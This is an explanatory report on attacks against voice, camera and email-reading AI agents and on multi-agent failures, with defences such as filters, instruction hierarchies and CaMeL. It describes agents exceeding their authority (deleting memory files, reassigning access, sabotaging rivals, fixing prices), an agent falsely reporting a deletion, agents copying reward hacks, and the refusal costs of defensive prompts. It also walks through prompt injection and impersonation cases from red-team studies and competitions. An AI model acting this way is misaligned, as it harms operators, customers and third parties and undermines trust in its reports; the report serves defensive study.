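The evidence that tone matters is weaker for better models. Qian and Li also tested GPT-4o with six deliveries of each request, and 15 of the 95 requests (16%) got a harmful answer to at least one delivery. A single neutral delivery succeeded about 2% of the time. Even if tone made no difference, six independent tries at that rate would succeed at least once about 12% of the time, which isn't far below 16%. Repeated tries at the same request are probably not independent, so tone may still matter for GPT-4o, but this result alone is poor evidence for it. The study also relied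 mainly on synthetic English speech.

Ordinary audio problems may also weaken safeguards. In a passage of the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) quoted by ConductAtlas, OpenAI reported "anecdotal evidence" that background noise, echoes and low-quality audio made the model less robust, and that interruptions had a similar effect. A caller with a poor connection on a busy street could cause all of these unintentionally.

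### What a defence costs

Making voice models more cautious can also make them refuse harmless requests. Feng and colleagues tested ten open models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless spoken requests, with two defences. These were the quick filter on incoming speech and a defensive prompt, which is a standing instruction telling the model to be cautious. Attack success in the table is an average over plain harmful requests and five kinds of attack. The benign refusal rate (BRR) is the share of harmless requests that the system refused.

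| Defence | Average attack success | Benign refusal rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.245 | 0.171 |
| Filter on incoming speech | 0.165 | 0.307 |
| Defensive prompt | 0.064 | 0.461 |

The defensive prompt stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that used to succeed, but it also made the models refuse almost half of the harmless requests.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a service gets 1,000 requests, of which 10 are attacks. With no defence, 2 or 3 attacks succeed and the models refuse 169 harmless requests. With the defensive prompt, fewer than 1 attack succeeds on average, but the models refuse 456 harmless requests. That is roughly 160 extra refusals for each attack prevented. The filter causes fewer extra refusals but also prevents fewer attacks, so its ratio is about the same, at nearly 170 extra refusals per attack prevented.

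An agent would refuse ordinary callers less often than these numbers suggest. The harmless requests come from JailbreakBench, a test whose harmless questions are designed to resemble harmful ones, and few people phone an agent to ask such questions. Still, a bank could not run a phone line that refused even a tenth of its honest customers, though a service that helps with something dangerous might accept a high refusal rate.

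The filter is also less effective against some attacks than the averages suggest. It cut the success rate of openly harmful spoken prompts from 0.176 to 0.004, but when attackers could try the same request in up to 20 different voices and speaking styles, it cut their success rate only from 0.458 to 0.441. Feng and colleagues did not test closed commercial systems, which may do much better.

Restricting what an agent can reach avoids part of this trade-off. In *Aegis*, Li, Chen and Wei (2026) had an automated caller attack voice agents for a bank, an IT help desk and a logistics company. When the agents could query a database but not read its raw records, attempts to get past identity checks or extract private data stopped working. But callers could still waste the agents' time, talk them into granting extra privileges or feed them false instructions. In these attacks, the agents took actions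 they were permitted to take, but for callers who weren't entitled to request them.

### Copying and recognising voices

A speech-to-speech model can accidentally imitate its user's voice, which a chain with a fixed synthetic voice can't do. DailyAI's *GPT-4o system card highlights weird voice assistant risks* (2024) reports that during OpenAI's testing, GPT-4o shouted "No!" and continued in a voice like the user's. This can happen because the model learned to continue recordings of conversations, where the next voice may belong to either speaker.

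OpenAI's remedy was to allow only preset voices. Its red team (people who attack a system to find faults) found that GPT-Live complied with policy on voice cloning and impersonation by default, but OpenAI published no figures. GPT-Live-1 now also offers developers custom voices, so safety depends more on whether the person whose voice is used has agreed. Scammers can clone voices with other tools, and OpenAI's rule that developers must disclose when a caller is an AI won't stop them.

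The *GPT-4o System Card* also covers identifying speakers and guessing their traits from their voices. A few seconds of speech can suggest a person's age, sex, health or country of origin. An agent that handles loan enquiries might treat someone worse because of a guess based on their accent, and nobody reading the transcript would know why.

The agent needs to make some of these guesses, so they shouldn't all be forbidden. To protect a child on the phone, it must be allowed to notice that the caller sounds like a child, and to ignore Ben in Ana's kitchen, it must be able to tell their voices apart. A reasonable compromise would let an agent use these cues to be more careful during a call, but bar it from storing them or using them to decide what someone is entitled to. This rule is hard to enforce inside a single model.

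### How much the voice tests show

OpenAI tested GPT-Live-1 against the older Advanced Voice Mode on two sets of difficult prompts. One set came from recordings that users agreed to share, and the other from synthetic speech that OpenAI created to test its safety policies. Higher scores mean safer responses.

| Category | Real recordings, old model | Real recordings, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic speech, old model | Synthetic speech, GPT-Live-1 |
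| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The new model is probably safer overall, but the comparison favours it. As with its mental health tests, OpenAI chose cases that the old models were handling badly. Some of those failures were presumably bad luck, so a new model of the same quality would have done better on those cases.

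Emotional reliance is the most worrying row in the table. Its score rose a lot on synthetic speech but fell on real recordings, which tend to involve longer histories and more ambiguous situations. OpenAI notes that the fall is not statistically significant, and the loneliness trial detected no difference between voice and text. But if the synthetic and real results do disagree, the real recordings are the better guide to what happens in people's homes.

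Alibaba's comparison with GPT-Realtime-2 is based on much less evidence. Five testers each held ten conversations with each model, one for each category of risk, and adapted their attacks to its replies. An automatic judge passed 46 of the 50 sessions with Alibaba's model (92%) and 48 of the 50 with GPT-Realtime-2 (96%). The 95% confidence intervals are about 81% to 97% for Alibaba's model and 87% to 99% for GPT-Realtime-2, so the test can't show which model is safer.

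A larger test had the opposite result. Alibaba ran 200 scripted multi-turn attacks in each of two languages. They succeeded against its own model 26% of the time in Chinese and 23.5% in English, compared with 42% and 30% against GPT-Realtime-2. I would trust the larger sample more if Alibaba hadn't written the attacks itself. Alibaba acknowledges most of these limits and lists larger human studies as future work.

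### Live cameras

Google's Gemini Live lets people share their camera or screen during a conversation. GPT-Live launched without video, but OpenAI said video was coming, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time*. A camera usually gives the model a stream of still images, which it processes together with the user's words.

Any writing in those images therefore enters the same input as the user's request. Suppose Ana points her phone at a café noticeboard and asks her agent to add Saturday's concert to her calendar. If a flyer there includes a line addressed to AI assistants, the agent may treat it as an instruction from Ana, which makes the line a printed form of prompt injection. A provider can block an email account that sends such messages, but a flyer has no account to block, and it can affect the agent of anyone who points a camera at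 it.

Cameras also make it easier to identify strangers. A provider can train its model to refuse to name people from their faces, but an operator could still connect an agent to a separate face-search tool. In 2024 two Harvard students linked Meta's camera glasses to a face-search website and looked up strangers' names and home addresses. The agent may not need a face, since a name badge and company logo are often enough to identify someone through a web search.

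Someone who walks past Ana's phone camera hasn't agreed to be filmed. When a user agrees to share audio recordings with a provider, those recordings may also include the voice of a guest who never agreed. OpenAI filters personal information from the recordings it uses for tests, which helps, but it doesn't give the guest a choice. Smart glasses are worse for bystanders than phones because people can't easily tell when the glasses are recording. Deleting images immediately would protect bystanders but, like deleting text logs, would make later investigations harder.

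Wrong descriptions are most dangerous for people who can't check them. Be My Eyes, an app for blind people, has offered AI descriptions of photos since 2023. If an agent misreads the label on a 50-milligram tablet as 5 milligrams, a sighted user may notice the mistake, but a blind user may take the tablet. Even an agent that was right 99% of the time would give someone who asked it 30 questions a day about two wrong answers a week, and nothing in its voice would mark them as wrong.

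Blind people may still be better off with the agent, since the alternative is often to wait for a volunteer or guess. The agent could read labels out word for word, ask for a second angle when an image is blurred, and refer the user to a person for help with medicines and road crossings. This is harder with a live stream than with a photo, because the user is moving and an answer about whether the road is clear can be out of date by the time the agent finishes saying it.

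## What happens when outsiders and other agents can send it messages?

An email costs almost nothing to send and goes straight into the model's input, whereas a flyer affects an agent only if someone points a camera at the flyer. The email's sender may be a person who wants to misuse the agent, or another agent that such a person has already misled.

### Why an agent obeys strangers

Most software keeps commands and data apart. If Ben sends Ana a bank transfer and types "pay me back double" in the message field, the bank's computers store the text and show it to her. They never act on it, because the programmers decided in advance which fields hold commands.

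A language model has no such fields. It receives Ben's email and Ana's instructions as one run of text. The labels and training that set them apart only make the model more likely to follow Ana, so a cleverly written email can still get it to follow Ben instead.

The name on a message doesn't prove who sent it, because many chat services let people pick any display name. An instruction to obey only Ana doesn't help the model tell which of two messages signed "Ana" is really hers.

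Suppose Ana asks her agent whether anything urgent came in overnight. One email looks like an advertisement but also tells the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the agent obeys, Ana gets a summary of her other mail and misses the deadline. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a very similar scenario in a public competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* They point out that users tend to see only the agent's final answer. A log of tool calls would reveal the attack, but these logs are usually too long for a person to check.

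### Three abilities that are dangerous together

The harm a misled agent can do depends on what else it can reach. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, content from outsiders and a way to send messages out. Removing any one of these makes stealing data much harder. For example, an agent that reads strangers' emails can't leak private data if it has no access to any or can't send anything out.

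Meta turned a similar idea into a design rule, the "Rule of Two", under which an agent that works without human supervision should have at most two of the three abilities. Meta's version of the third ability covers any change to the outside world, since an agent that can't send email may still be able to delete files.

The rule is sensible, but it limits what an agent can do on its own. To move a single meeting, Ana's agent has to read Ben's email, check her private calendar and send a reply, so it needs all three abilities. Under the rule, Ana would have to approve the change herself, even though she got the agent to avoid such chores.

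### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* gives the most detailed record of agents under this kind of pressure. Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents, and twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break them. The agents had email and Discord accounts. They also had shell access, so they could run any command on their own cloud machines, in some cases with administrator rights.

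In most of the eleven main cases the researchers wrote up, someone with no authority over an agent got it to do something its operator would not have wanted. Not all of the cases are attacks. In one, an agent taught another to download research papers, and in another, Kimi K2.5's provider kept cutting off answers about Hong Kong politics.

Outsiders could often get agents to act just by asking. Two agents, Mira and Doug, listed, created and transferred files for a researcher who had no authority over them, as long as nothing looked openly harmful. Another researcher complained to a third agent, Ash, about a lost message and a looming deadline. Ash responded with a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher, and then sent the full text of nine unrelated emails.

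The researchers also planted a Social Security number, bank details and medical information in the mailbox of an agent called Jarvis. Jarvis refused when an outsider asked for the Social Security number, but when the outsider asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis sent it with the number included. The refusal seems to have depended on how sensitive the request sounded rather than on what the email contained.

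In the most damaging case, a researcher took the display name of Ash's operator, Chris. Ash refused in a channel where it had already dealt with the researcher, after comparing the account's fixed user ID with Chris's. But in a new private channel, Ash had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the name. It deleted its own memory and instruction files at the impostor's request and reassigned administrative access. In a later test, another researcher posing as Chris got Ash to email its whole contact list an invented accusation against a named man.

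Ash also reported finishing a job it had not done. An outsider asked it to delete an email containing a secret, but Ash had no tool for deleting emails. Under pressure, it reset its own email software instead and announced that the secret was gone. The email was still on the mail company's server, where Chris could read it, but Ash had lost access to the mailbox. Ash had asked for confirmation before the reset, but from the outsider rather than Chris.

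A false report like this can do more damage than a failure the agent admits, because the operator has no reason to check. If Ana reads that her agent has deleted a confidential file, she will probably stop worrying about it.

Refusals didn't always last. One outsider got Ash to consult an external document for rules, then added harmful ones to it. Ash refused to follow them about half the time, but the outsider reworded the rules after each refusal, and Ash eventually complied in every case. Its actions included removing several researchers from the Discord server.

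### What the agents resisted

Shapira and colleagues also describe five cases in which their attempts failed or the agents behaved better than expected. One agent refused to pass on hidden instructions to other agents, whether they came as encoded text or inside an image. It also turned down more than 14 variations of a request that carried fake marks of authority. Ash refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even when the researcher called it a harmless exercise. Jarvis, which had leaked the bank details, refused to alter them in the stored emails.

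The agents Doug and Mira both ran on Claude Opus 4.6, but when they received the same request to move a file, Mira complied and Doug refused. Doug later warned Mira that the researcher was probing them both, and Mira announced that it would stop complying. That was a good outcome, but the researchers found no lasting record of this decision in Mira's memory files, so Mira may well have complied again the following week.

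The study can't provide failure rates because the researchers were looking for examples and did not write up every unsuccessful attempt. Several tried and failed to impersonate the operator before one succeeded. Most of the worst failures involved Ash and Jarvis, which ran on Kimi K2.5, but Ash also got a large share of the researchers' attention, so this is poor evidence that Claude is safer.

The set-up also made failures more likely. OpenClaw's developers advise against letting several people use an agent, or giving untrusted people direct access to a channel such as Discord. The researchers did both, and gave the agents unrestricted tools. The developers could fairly object that the researchers tested the product in a way its instructions advise against. That objection is strong for the cases where strangers ran commands, but weaker for the email cases, because companies now sell agents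 to handle email, and email can come from strangers.

### How often attacks succeed

Competitions provide better numbers because many people attack the same models and a judge counts the successes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3%, and every model eventually failed on every type of forbidden behaviour. Attacks hidden in outside content worked better than attacks typed directly to the agent.

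Dziemian and colleagues ran a later competition solely on such hidden attacks. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer. The researchers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against the same models and two others. The table shows some of the results.

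| Model | Success rate in the competition | Success rate of replayed attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.8% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not in the competition | 16% |

The first column covers deliberate attacks, so it doesn't mean that one in 200 of all emails will take over an agent that runs on Opus 4.5. The attackers could also see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while someone who writes to Ana's agent usually has neither advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

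Other features of the competition make the rates look too low. A real attacker can read the agent's reply and build on it, which the rules didn't allow. The concealment rule also excludes harmful attacks that were visible to the user, even though telling Ana that the agent has sent her medical records to a stranger doesn't undo the harm. Opus 4.5 concealed the harmful action in only about a quarter of the cases where it took it, so it must have taken that action in about 2% of attempts, four times the headline rate. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate of harmful actions is about 16%.

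### Do better models solve the problem?

Better models help a lot. Attackers succeeded at least once against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, but against Opus 4.5 in only 13. Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 attempts, so if attackers spread their effort evenly, it resisted more than 300 in each of the other 24 scenarios. Gemini 3 Pro also resisted the replayed attacks much better than its predecessor, but nobody had tuned those attacks against it, which makes a new model look more robust than it is.

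However, a model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it resists attacks. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with the models' scores on a test of hard science questions and found only a weak correlation (r = −0.31), which was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Each developer's training seems to matter more than the model's general ability, so an operator can't rely on general scores to choose a model that resists attacks.

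Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025) found a similar gap between models in a simulated market, where agents for customers ordered meals or home repairs from agents for businesses. Some businesses tried to manipulate the customers' agents with fake credentials, false claims of popularity or prompt injections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune, but smaller models were vulnerable, and in the worst conditions some sent all their payments to the dishonest businesses.

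A model that resists manipulation can still make poor choices. In the same market, the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times greater than offering better quality did. A dishonest business that could answer first wouldn't need prompt injection.

Even a low attack success rate can be too high when attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who sent 100 emails would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because some tasks are much harder to attack than others, but an operator can't easily tell how hard their agent's task is to attack. The attacks that beat Opus 4.5, the strongest model in the replay, also worked on every other model at rates between 44% and 81%, so an attacker can often reuse them against weaker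 models.

Shapira and colleagues go further and call prompt injection "a structural feature" of these systems that developers can't fix, because instructions and data are the same kind of input. They are probably right that training alone can't guarantee safety from it. But people also receive both instructions and information as words, and a competent secretary still doesn't obey every letter that arrives. The difference between 8.5% and 0.5% shows that models can get much better at resisting prompt injection without structural changes. Whether 0.5% is low enough depends on how much harm the agent could do, which is greater if it manages a payroll than a reading list.

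### Defences when a message arrives

One defence is to train the model to rank instructions by their source. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on examples in which a lower-ranked source, such as a web page, contradicted a higher-ranked one, such as the operator. The model became much more robust, even to kinds of attack absent from its training, and lost little ability on ordinary tasks. The main drawback was that it sometimes refused harmless requests. This approach needs no extra software when a message arrives, and it is probably one reason the Claude and GPT models did well in the competition.

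Training a model to ignore injected instructions doesn't reliably stop attackers who adapt to it. Meta trained SecAlign 70B to do this, yet Dziemian and colleagues found it among the more vulnerable models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, including SecAlign, with attacks tuned to each one. They got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of old attacks that weren't designed for the defence being tested.

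A filter, like those on voice calls, can check each message before the agent reads it. It is cheap and works with any model, and a provider can update it for every customer in an afternoon. But it also flags some legitimate messages. If Ana gets 100 legitimate emails a day and the filter wrongly flags 1% of them, it will hold back about one a day, and she may eventually turn the filter off.

Filters also lack context. The same message, "Please forward the invoice to this address", can be a routine request from Ana's accountant or a theft attempt by someone else. Nasr and colleagues also got past filters by searching for messages that the filter allowed and the agent still obeyed. A filter is still worth having against careless attackers, who presumably send most of the attacks.

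CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, uses one part of an agent to read messages and a separate part to act. Suppose Ana tells her agent to move Thursday's meeting to whatever time Ben suggests.

1. A planning model sees only Ana's request and writes a short program: find Ben's email, extract a time, change the calendar and send Ben a confirmation.
2. A second model reads Ben's email. It has no tools and can only return the piece of information that the program needs, here a time.
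3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of information came from. Before each tool call it checks a security rule, for example that Ana's private notes may go only to people who already have access to them.

If Ben's email also contains an order to forward Ana's mail, the order has no effect, because the program has no forwarding step and the model that read the order can't call any tools. Unlike training and filters, this protection doesn't depend on a model recognising the attack, so rewording the message doesn't help the attacker. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs of this kind, partly because they found nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

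*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) reports that its system, CaMeL, completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL also used nearly three times as much text, which makes it slower and more expensive. Someone has to write the security rules, and the design is awkward for open-ended jobs. If Ana says "deal with whatever Ben needs", the plan has to depend on Ben's email, which CaMeL is meant to prevent.

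CaMeL was not among the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, so it has been tested less against determined attackers than those defences have. Its guarantee also does not cover some attacks. Ben can still lie about when he is free, and a hostile web page can still put false claims into a summary. If the security rules require Ana to approve too many actions, she may start approving them without reading. Even so, for an agent that handles money or medical records, this much protection seems worth a drop of 7 percentage points in tasks completed.

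### Checking who sent it

The software can also check the sender's identity before the model sees the message. The impostor who posed as Chris to Ash would have failed if the software had compared each sender's fixed account ID with Chris's. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the operator's ID in the agent's instructions. The check takes little work and has almost no effect on honest users. But an ID works on only one service, so an agent that uses email, Discord and phone calls needs a separate way to recognise its operator on each. Verified identifiers for agents raise further problems, which this report discusses with the other ways to limit damage.

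An identity check also doesn't vet a message's contents. Ben may be who he claims to be and still forward a newsletter with an injection in it. And if an attacker takes over the operator's account, their messages will come from the right ID.

Doug and Mira ran into this last problem. A researcher emailed them, falsely claiming to be their real operator, Andy, and saying that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord account. Both correctly refused to believe him. But they checked the story by asking the Discord account whether it was still Andy, and if the account had been stolen, the thief would have said yes. They also dismissed every other proof of identity he offered, so a real operator who had lost an account might have had no way to regain control through conversation.

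### The Binance theft

Stolen access also mattered most in the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. Binance's *Security Incident Update* of 30 October attributed the theft to an engineer's compromised laptop. The role of an internal AI tool emerged in a longer report on 3 November. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the sequence of events. In June, an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September, a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, infected his machine by running a coding test for a fictitious employer. On 20 October, the attackers used that machine and Binance's AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later,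 they used stolen credentials to drain the wallets.

People disagreed from the start about AI's role in the theft. The day after it, before the longer report, Sinkewicz (2026), in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, relayed Eric Schiffer's warning that the theft signalled a wave of AI hacking. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blamed staff who have AI write their code. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* quotes Ori Segal, the head of a security company, who argued that only the attackers' use of the victim's AI was new. He said that "none of it required a model" when discussing the other steps, which included the fake recruiter and the reused passwords.

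Segal's account fits the sequence of events best. By Landymore's own account, the first engineer wanted an AI coding tool but clicked a malicious advertisement and got a tampered copy of Homebrew, an ordinary program for installing software. Anyone looking for a developer tool could have made that mistake, so Landymore's headline is hard to defend. Schiffer's prediction may still come true, but this theft is weak evidence for it because most of the attack was old-fashioned fraud.

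The AI tool still mattered, since the attackers used it to get from one engineer's machine to two more. But they had already spent almost five months on the job and might well have found another route, so it is hard to say how much difference the tool made. The theft also doesn't look like a prompt injection. In Constantin's account, the attackers used the tool from a computer they already controlled, so they had no need to plant instructions in an email. A filter on incoming mail would have found nothing, and an identity check would probably have recognised the engineer's machine and let the request through.

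## What goes wrong among many agents that each behave well alone?

A group of agents can cause harm even when each agent would pass a safety test alone. Suppose an airline cancels a flight and 200 passengers ask their agents to find another seat. Each agent checks the booking site once a second until a seat appears, which would be harmless from one agent. Together they overload the site, and nobody gets a seat.

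Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, group such failures by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together, for example when two agents each assume the other has paid an invoice. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, which is roughly what happened to the passengers. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for example on prices. Training each agent to serve its principal faithfully doesn't prevent conflict, because the principals want different things. An error that does little harm in one agent can also grow as other agents act on it.

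### Messages that spread from agent to agent

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a test on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent acted for a person, woke every few minutes and had weeks of history with the others. The agents could post on a forum, send private messages, trade goods and vote on each other's posts. They ran on models from GPT-4o to versions of GPT-5.

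The researchers sent one agent a message that asked for its principal's private wallet data and told it to pass the request on. All six agents in the test group handed over the data and forwarded the request to a recipient they chose themselves. The message spread like a computer worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, but it was written in ordinary language. It returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their limits on actions. By then it had used over 100 model calls, at the victims' expense.

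A simple model with made-up numbers illustrates when such a message spreads. Suppose each agent that receives the message forwards it to *k* others with probability *p*. Each recipient then produces *kp* new recipients on average, so the message spreads if *kp* is above 1 and dies out if below 1. With *k* = 3 and *p* = 0.8, *kp* is 2.4, and the message reaches about 80 new agents at the fifth step.

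If a share *r* of the agents always resist, the growth factor falls to 2.4 × (1 − *r*). The message dies out only if this factor is below 1, which requires *r* to exceed 1 − 1/2.4, or about 58%. If half the agents resist, the message still spreads, but the fifth step reaches two or three new agents instead of 80. A platform can also reduce *k*. Microsoft's worm went to one agent at a time, so it could circulate but not multiply, and a 10% chance of refusal at each step would have ended it after about ten agents on average. Microsoft Research recommends limiting how fast and how far messages can travel, which works even if the agents remain gullible.

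The model assumes that agents resist independently, which is unrealistic when many of them run on the same model and share its weaknesses.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured how readily agents adopt and pass on an idea. They put one agent with a message to spread into a team of six assigned to write software. Harmless ideas, such as a passion for saving whales, spread more easily than harmful ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 resisted an ideology of AI supremacy, while Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 were susceptible. Ideas also spread much less when they had to pass through a single intermediary to reach the rest of the team.

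A brief warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is "real but currently limited", which seems right for now. Attackers may learn to get around the warning, as they did with most published defences against prompt injection, but it takes almost no effort to add.

### False agreement

In another of Microsoft's tests, the researchers got one agent to post a made-up accusation against a second agent, and nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents. The agent that posted the accusation wrote 108 of them, and the other 41 agents averaged nearly five each. Some agents invented evidence of their own. One called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

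The researchers also faked corroboration. Three accounts contacted an agent about an invented audit, and each vouched for the other two. The agent checked the story with the accounts it had been pointed to, and they agreed, but this wasn't independent confirmation because the researchers controlled all three. Many agents complied. One named five of its private correspondents and summarised each conversation, and another let the attacker add text to its instructions. Doug and Mira, the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, made much the same mistake when they asked a suspect account whether it was genuine.

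Some agents did resist. One remarked that "a chorus is not a credential". Another wrote a manifesto about privacy that became a top post, and other agents later repeated its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. Good habits can spread between agents too. Microsoft Research doesn't report what share of agents resisted, so its results can't be compared with the 58% in the model.

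Telling agents to distrust each other more would cause a different problem. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a test in which groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all the agents knew favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also held private facts that should have been enough to identify the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of runs, and groups of the other models did so in 17% to 36%.

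Agents therefore need to judge claims by the evidence for them, even when that means believing one dissenter over a crowd. People also find this hard, but courts, reputations and long memories help them.

### How identical models fail together

Copies of a model tend to make the same choices, whereas people working separately usually make different ones. When Anthropic started 30 copies of a model at the same moment and asked them to build a game, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. That was harmless, but the same tendency can exhaust a shared resource.

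In another experiment, Anthropic's agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They quickly set up programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. This is the airline example in practice, with each agent only trying to finish its work.

Shared mistakes can be dangerous even if they are no more common than independent ones. If 1,000 agents manage savings and each has a 1% chance per day of wrongly selling everything, an average of ten will do so per day, whether or not their mistakes are independent. When the mistakes are independent, about ten agents sell on a typical day, which barely affects the market. But if all the agents make the same mistake at the same time, none wrongly sell on 99 days out of 100, and on the other day all 1,000 sell at once,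 which can crash the market.

Small differences between agents can prevent some of this. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine identical agents that shared resources and could together complete up to eight jobs. With a model called Sol, groups completed an average of 6.0 jobs when the agents received no number in their instructions, 5.1 when all nine received the same number, and 7.3 when each received a different one. Gemini groups completed 5.0 jobs with no number and 7.3 with different ones. The different numbers presumably helped the agents make different choices from one another. They didn't have this effect on agents running on Haiku, which all chose the same option whatever number they had.

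Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more than its test agents because they will have different histories and developers. That is probably true of agents with different owners, but less true inside one company, which may run hundreds of agents with the same model and instructions.

### Sabotage and price fixing

To test conflict, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Over four hours, the agents kept overwriting each other's work. With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and responded with sabotage. They locked each other's accounts, set up programs to shut down their rivals' work automatically, and disguised their own code as someone else's.

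Anthropic ran this 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, cleaned up their malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

The truce figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. In some runs it first locked the other agents out and only later restored their access. In several others, the agents held a speed contest between the languages, and the losing agents dropped their users' instructions. This ended the conflict peacefully, but users who had asked for a losing language would probably have wanted to be consulted before the agents switched to another.

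Too much cooperation can also be harmful. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that cost each of them the same amount, and told each to maximise its own profit. In such a market, sellers normally undercut each other until prices are close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but the private agreements are better evidence of collusion because honest competition can also make prices equal.

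Each seller served its principal well, at the customers' expense. An operator who tested one of these agents on its own would have seen it selling diligently. The lessons of the two experiments also conflict, since an agent trained to make peace with its rivals may be quicker to fix prices with them.

### How cheating spreads

Agents that build on each other's work can also pick up bad habits such as reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that a correct program would always fail it. They were forbidden to write code just to satisfy the test and told to report the problem instead.

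When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared file that showed what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching the cheat didn't reliably stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the file copied it. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Presumably, the label suggested that cheating was allowed, and the code showed how to do it. Rejection removes only the apparent permission, so it would be safer to delete the code as well, though Vaid didn't test that.

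Even among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading a sentence explaining that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. Some of what looks like peer pressure may therefore be agents misreading what the operator wants. That would be easier to fix, since the operator writes the instructions.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Where they posted warnings, it was 12% at the end. In a smaller test, one warning left 20% of agents cheating if it came before anyone had accepted the cheat, and 82% if it came after the system had accepted it. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

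Nearly all of these results come from one model, GPT-5.6-luna. Other OpenAI models and two small open ones also copied accepted cheats more often than they cheated alone, but Claude Opus 5.5 never copied one and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But as Vaid notes, Hu and colleagues found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### When safety is nobody's job

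Operators divide work among agents because it often works better. In one of Anthropic's tests, 45 agents that shared a forum found 266 software vulnerabilities, most of which agents working separately had missed. The group also searched more widely, however, and used about four times as much text. But when a job is divided, each agent may look after its own part while nobody checks the whole.

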